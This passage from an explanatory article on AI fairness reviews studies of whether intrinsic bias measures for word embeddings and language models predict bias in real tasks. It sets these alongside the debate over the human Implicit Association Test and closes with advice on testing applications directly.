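Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, tested this explanation. They used the jobs and pronouns from the coreference test as the WEAT's word lists. Across 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias, WEAT scores correlated with the application's bias at 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 when they used the standard lists.

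These high correlations come from favourable conditions. Katô and Miyao had deliberately strengthened or weakened the associations of the matched words and their close neighbours, so the sets probably differed more than ordinary models do. Even when the WEAT score was 0, the application had a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching the words also helped little with hate speech detection, where the correlations for gender were between −0.14 and 0.33, probably because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

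### Hidden bias can return

An intrinsic score can also reveal something that a test of the application misses. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov trained RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, to predict people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between the share of women and the share of men whose job the model identified correctly. With ordinary training, this difference had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women in the occupation, so the model recognised nurses better when they were women.

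The team then trained the model on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of women and men in each job, and the correlation fell to 0.32. To test whether this had removed the bias or only hidden it, they froze everything except the last layer, which turns the internal vectors into a prediction, and retrained that layer on the original data. The correlation rose back to 0.70, so most of the bias had evidently stayed in the rest of the model.

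CEAT gave the same effect size, 0.22, after ordinary and balanced training. A better indicator was how easily a second program could learn to predict gender from the model's vectors. In a separate experiment on coreference resolution, this measure explained 82% of the variation in the application's performance gap, compared with 25% for CEAT. But it also depends on using data that match the application. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the analysis for the occupation task, taking the internal measure from the coreference sentences instead of the biographies, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias.

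Chat models may have a similar problem. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, compared models' internal representations with the text they generated from the same neutral prompts. As the title indicates, alignment training reduced the bias in the text but not in the representations. A company that retrains a model after testing it should therefore test it again.

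### From short answers to longer tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a short test predicts bias in longer writing. For the short test, they gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 models, a job name followed by *is*, and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. For the longer writing, the same models wrote children's bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners, each about a person with a given job. Half of the 40 jobs were held mostly by women, and half mostly by men.

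Scores on the short test did not correlate significantly with bias in any of the longer tasks. Using the short test to choose the least biased model worked no better than choosing at random. Bias in one of the three longer tasks also mostly did not predict bias in the others, so the results of even a realistic test may apply only to the task it uses.

With nine models, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The short test may also be poor, because *he* and *she* are unlikely words after "accountant is", and a different association test might do better. Lum and colleagues also warn that nobody has validated their longer tasks as guides to real decisions.

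Lin and Li claim that prompts predict task behaviour better than word vectors do. Their claim rests partly on Bai and colleagues' decision test, in which the list GPT-4 had sorted was still in its context when it made its decisions. Separate tasks would provide stronger evidence.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) ran such a test on eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but for social class in Chile, not gender. In the association task, each model divided 100 probability points among possible outcomes for a person with a given surname, such as attending a prestigious university. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, the only model where it was not significant, to 62 for Gemini.

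In the decision task, the models scored applications for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Each application appeared with both kinds of surname and the same evidence. Gemini and Claude, which had two of the largest association scores, showed almost no difference in their decisions between the two kinds of surname. The correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20 across the eight models (p = 0.63) and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair (p = 0.57).

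The result shows that a strong association need not affect a decision. It is weaker evidence about whether associations predict decision bias where such bias exists, because most of the models showed hardly any. Every application also contained clear evidence of merit, and a model may rely more on a surname, or on a woman's first name, when the prompt contains little else about the person. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a comparable study of gender on current models.

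### The dispute over the human test

Psychologists have argued for years about whether the Implicit Association Test predicts what people do. In 2009, Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues combined 122 research reports covering about 14,900 participants. Test scores correlated with judgments, behaviour and physical reactions at 0.274 on average. Answers to direct questions correlated more strongly overall, at 0.361, but the test predicted behaviour between Black and white people better.

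In 2013, Oswald and colleagues analysed studies of racial and ethnic discrimination and found correlations between test scores and behaviour of about 0.15 for race and 0.12 for ethnicity. They concluded that the test did no better than simple direct questions. The two analyses differ partly because Oswald and colleagues included more results where theory did not predict a correlation. A correlation of 0.274 explains about 7.5% of the variation in behaviour, and one of 0.15 explains about 2%.

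Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that small correlations can matter when the effects reach many people, or the same person many times. A larger analysis of 217 reports by Kurdi and colleagues in 2019 found an average correlation of about 0.1 between test scores and behaviour, with wide variation between studies. Correlations were higher when the test and the behaviour corresponded closely, much as in Katô and Miyao's work on word vectors. Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies in 2019 that tried to change people's scores, and found no evidence that changing the scores changed behaviour.

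These correlations describe differences between people, so they don't indicate how well a score predicts differences between models. But the comparison shows that a test can detect an average association well and still predict individual behaviour poorly.

Testers of language models also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can give a model the same application thousands of times and change only the name. If each version starts a new conversation, the earlier ones can't affect the model's response. Testers seldom need to predict a model's behaviour from an association score, because they can measure the behaviour directly.

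### When to test the task itself

Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, call a measure actionable to the degree that its results "enable informed action". For most users, the useful action after an association test is deciding what to test next.

A low score gives no assurance about an application that uses different words, a different language or different settings from the test. A model that assigns *career* and *family* evenly to women and men may still write different reference letters for them. A low score also means little if the model refused many prompts, failed to follow the instructions or was fine-tuned after the test. When an application affects people's jobs, education or health, the user should test the application itself, whatever the association score.

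A high score is most worrying when the application involves the same groups and stereotype as the test. If a model strongly associates men with leadership, an employer should test it before using it to choose managers, but the same score is a weak reason to test a tool that only corrects spelling. Testing is even more important when the hiring model has little information about each candidate or has to choose between two of them.

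In a simple task test, the tester asks the model for reference letters, giving it the same facts about a student under several female and male names, then compares how often the letters mention leadership or friendliness. In an example from Lin and Li, the letter for Kelly praises her interpersonal skills and the one for Joseph calls him a natural leader. The tester needs many pairs of letters because a single pair could differ by chance.

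For hiring, the tester submits the same applications with the names swapped and compares the scores. It helps to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be harmless. Abdullah X set this limit at 0.10 standard deviations and used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Five of the eight models passed the test.

Llama 4 Maverick's scores favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations, just inside the limit. But the 95% interval ran from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true difference could be nearly twice the limit. A tester with this result would need more applications before treating the difference as harmless.
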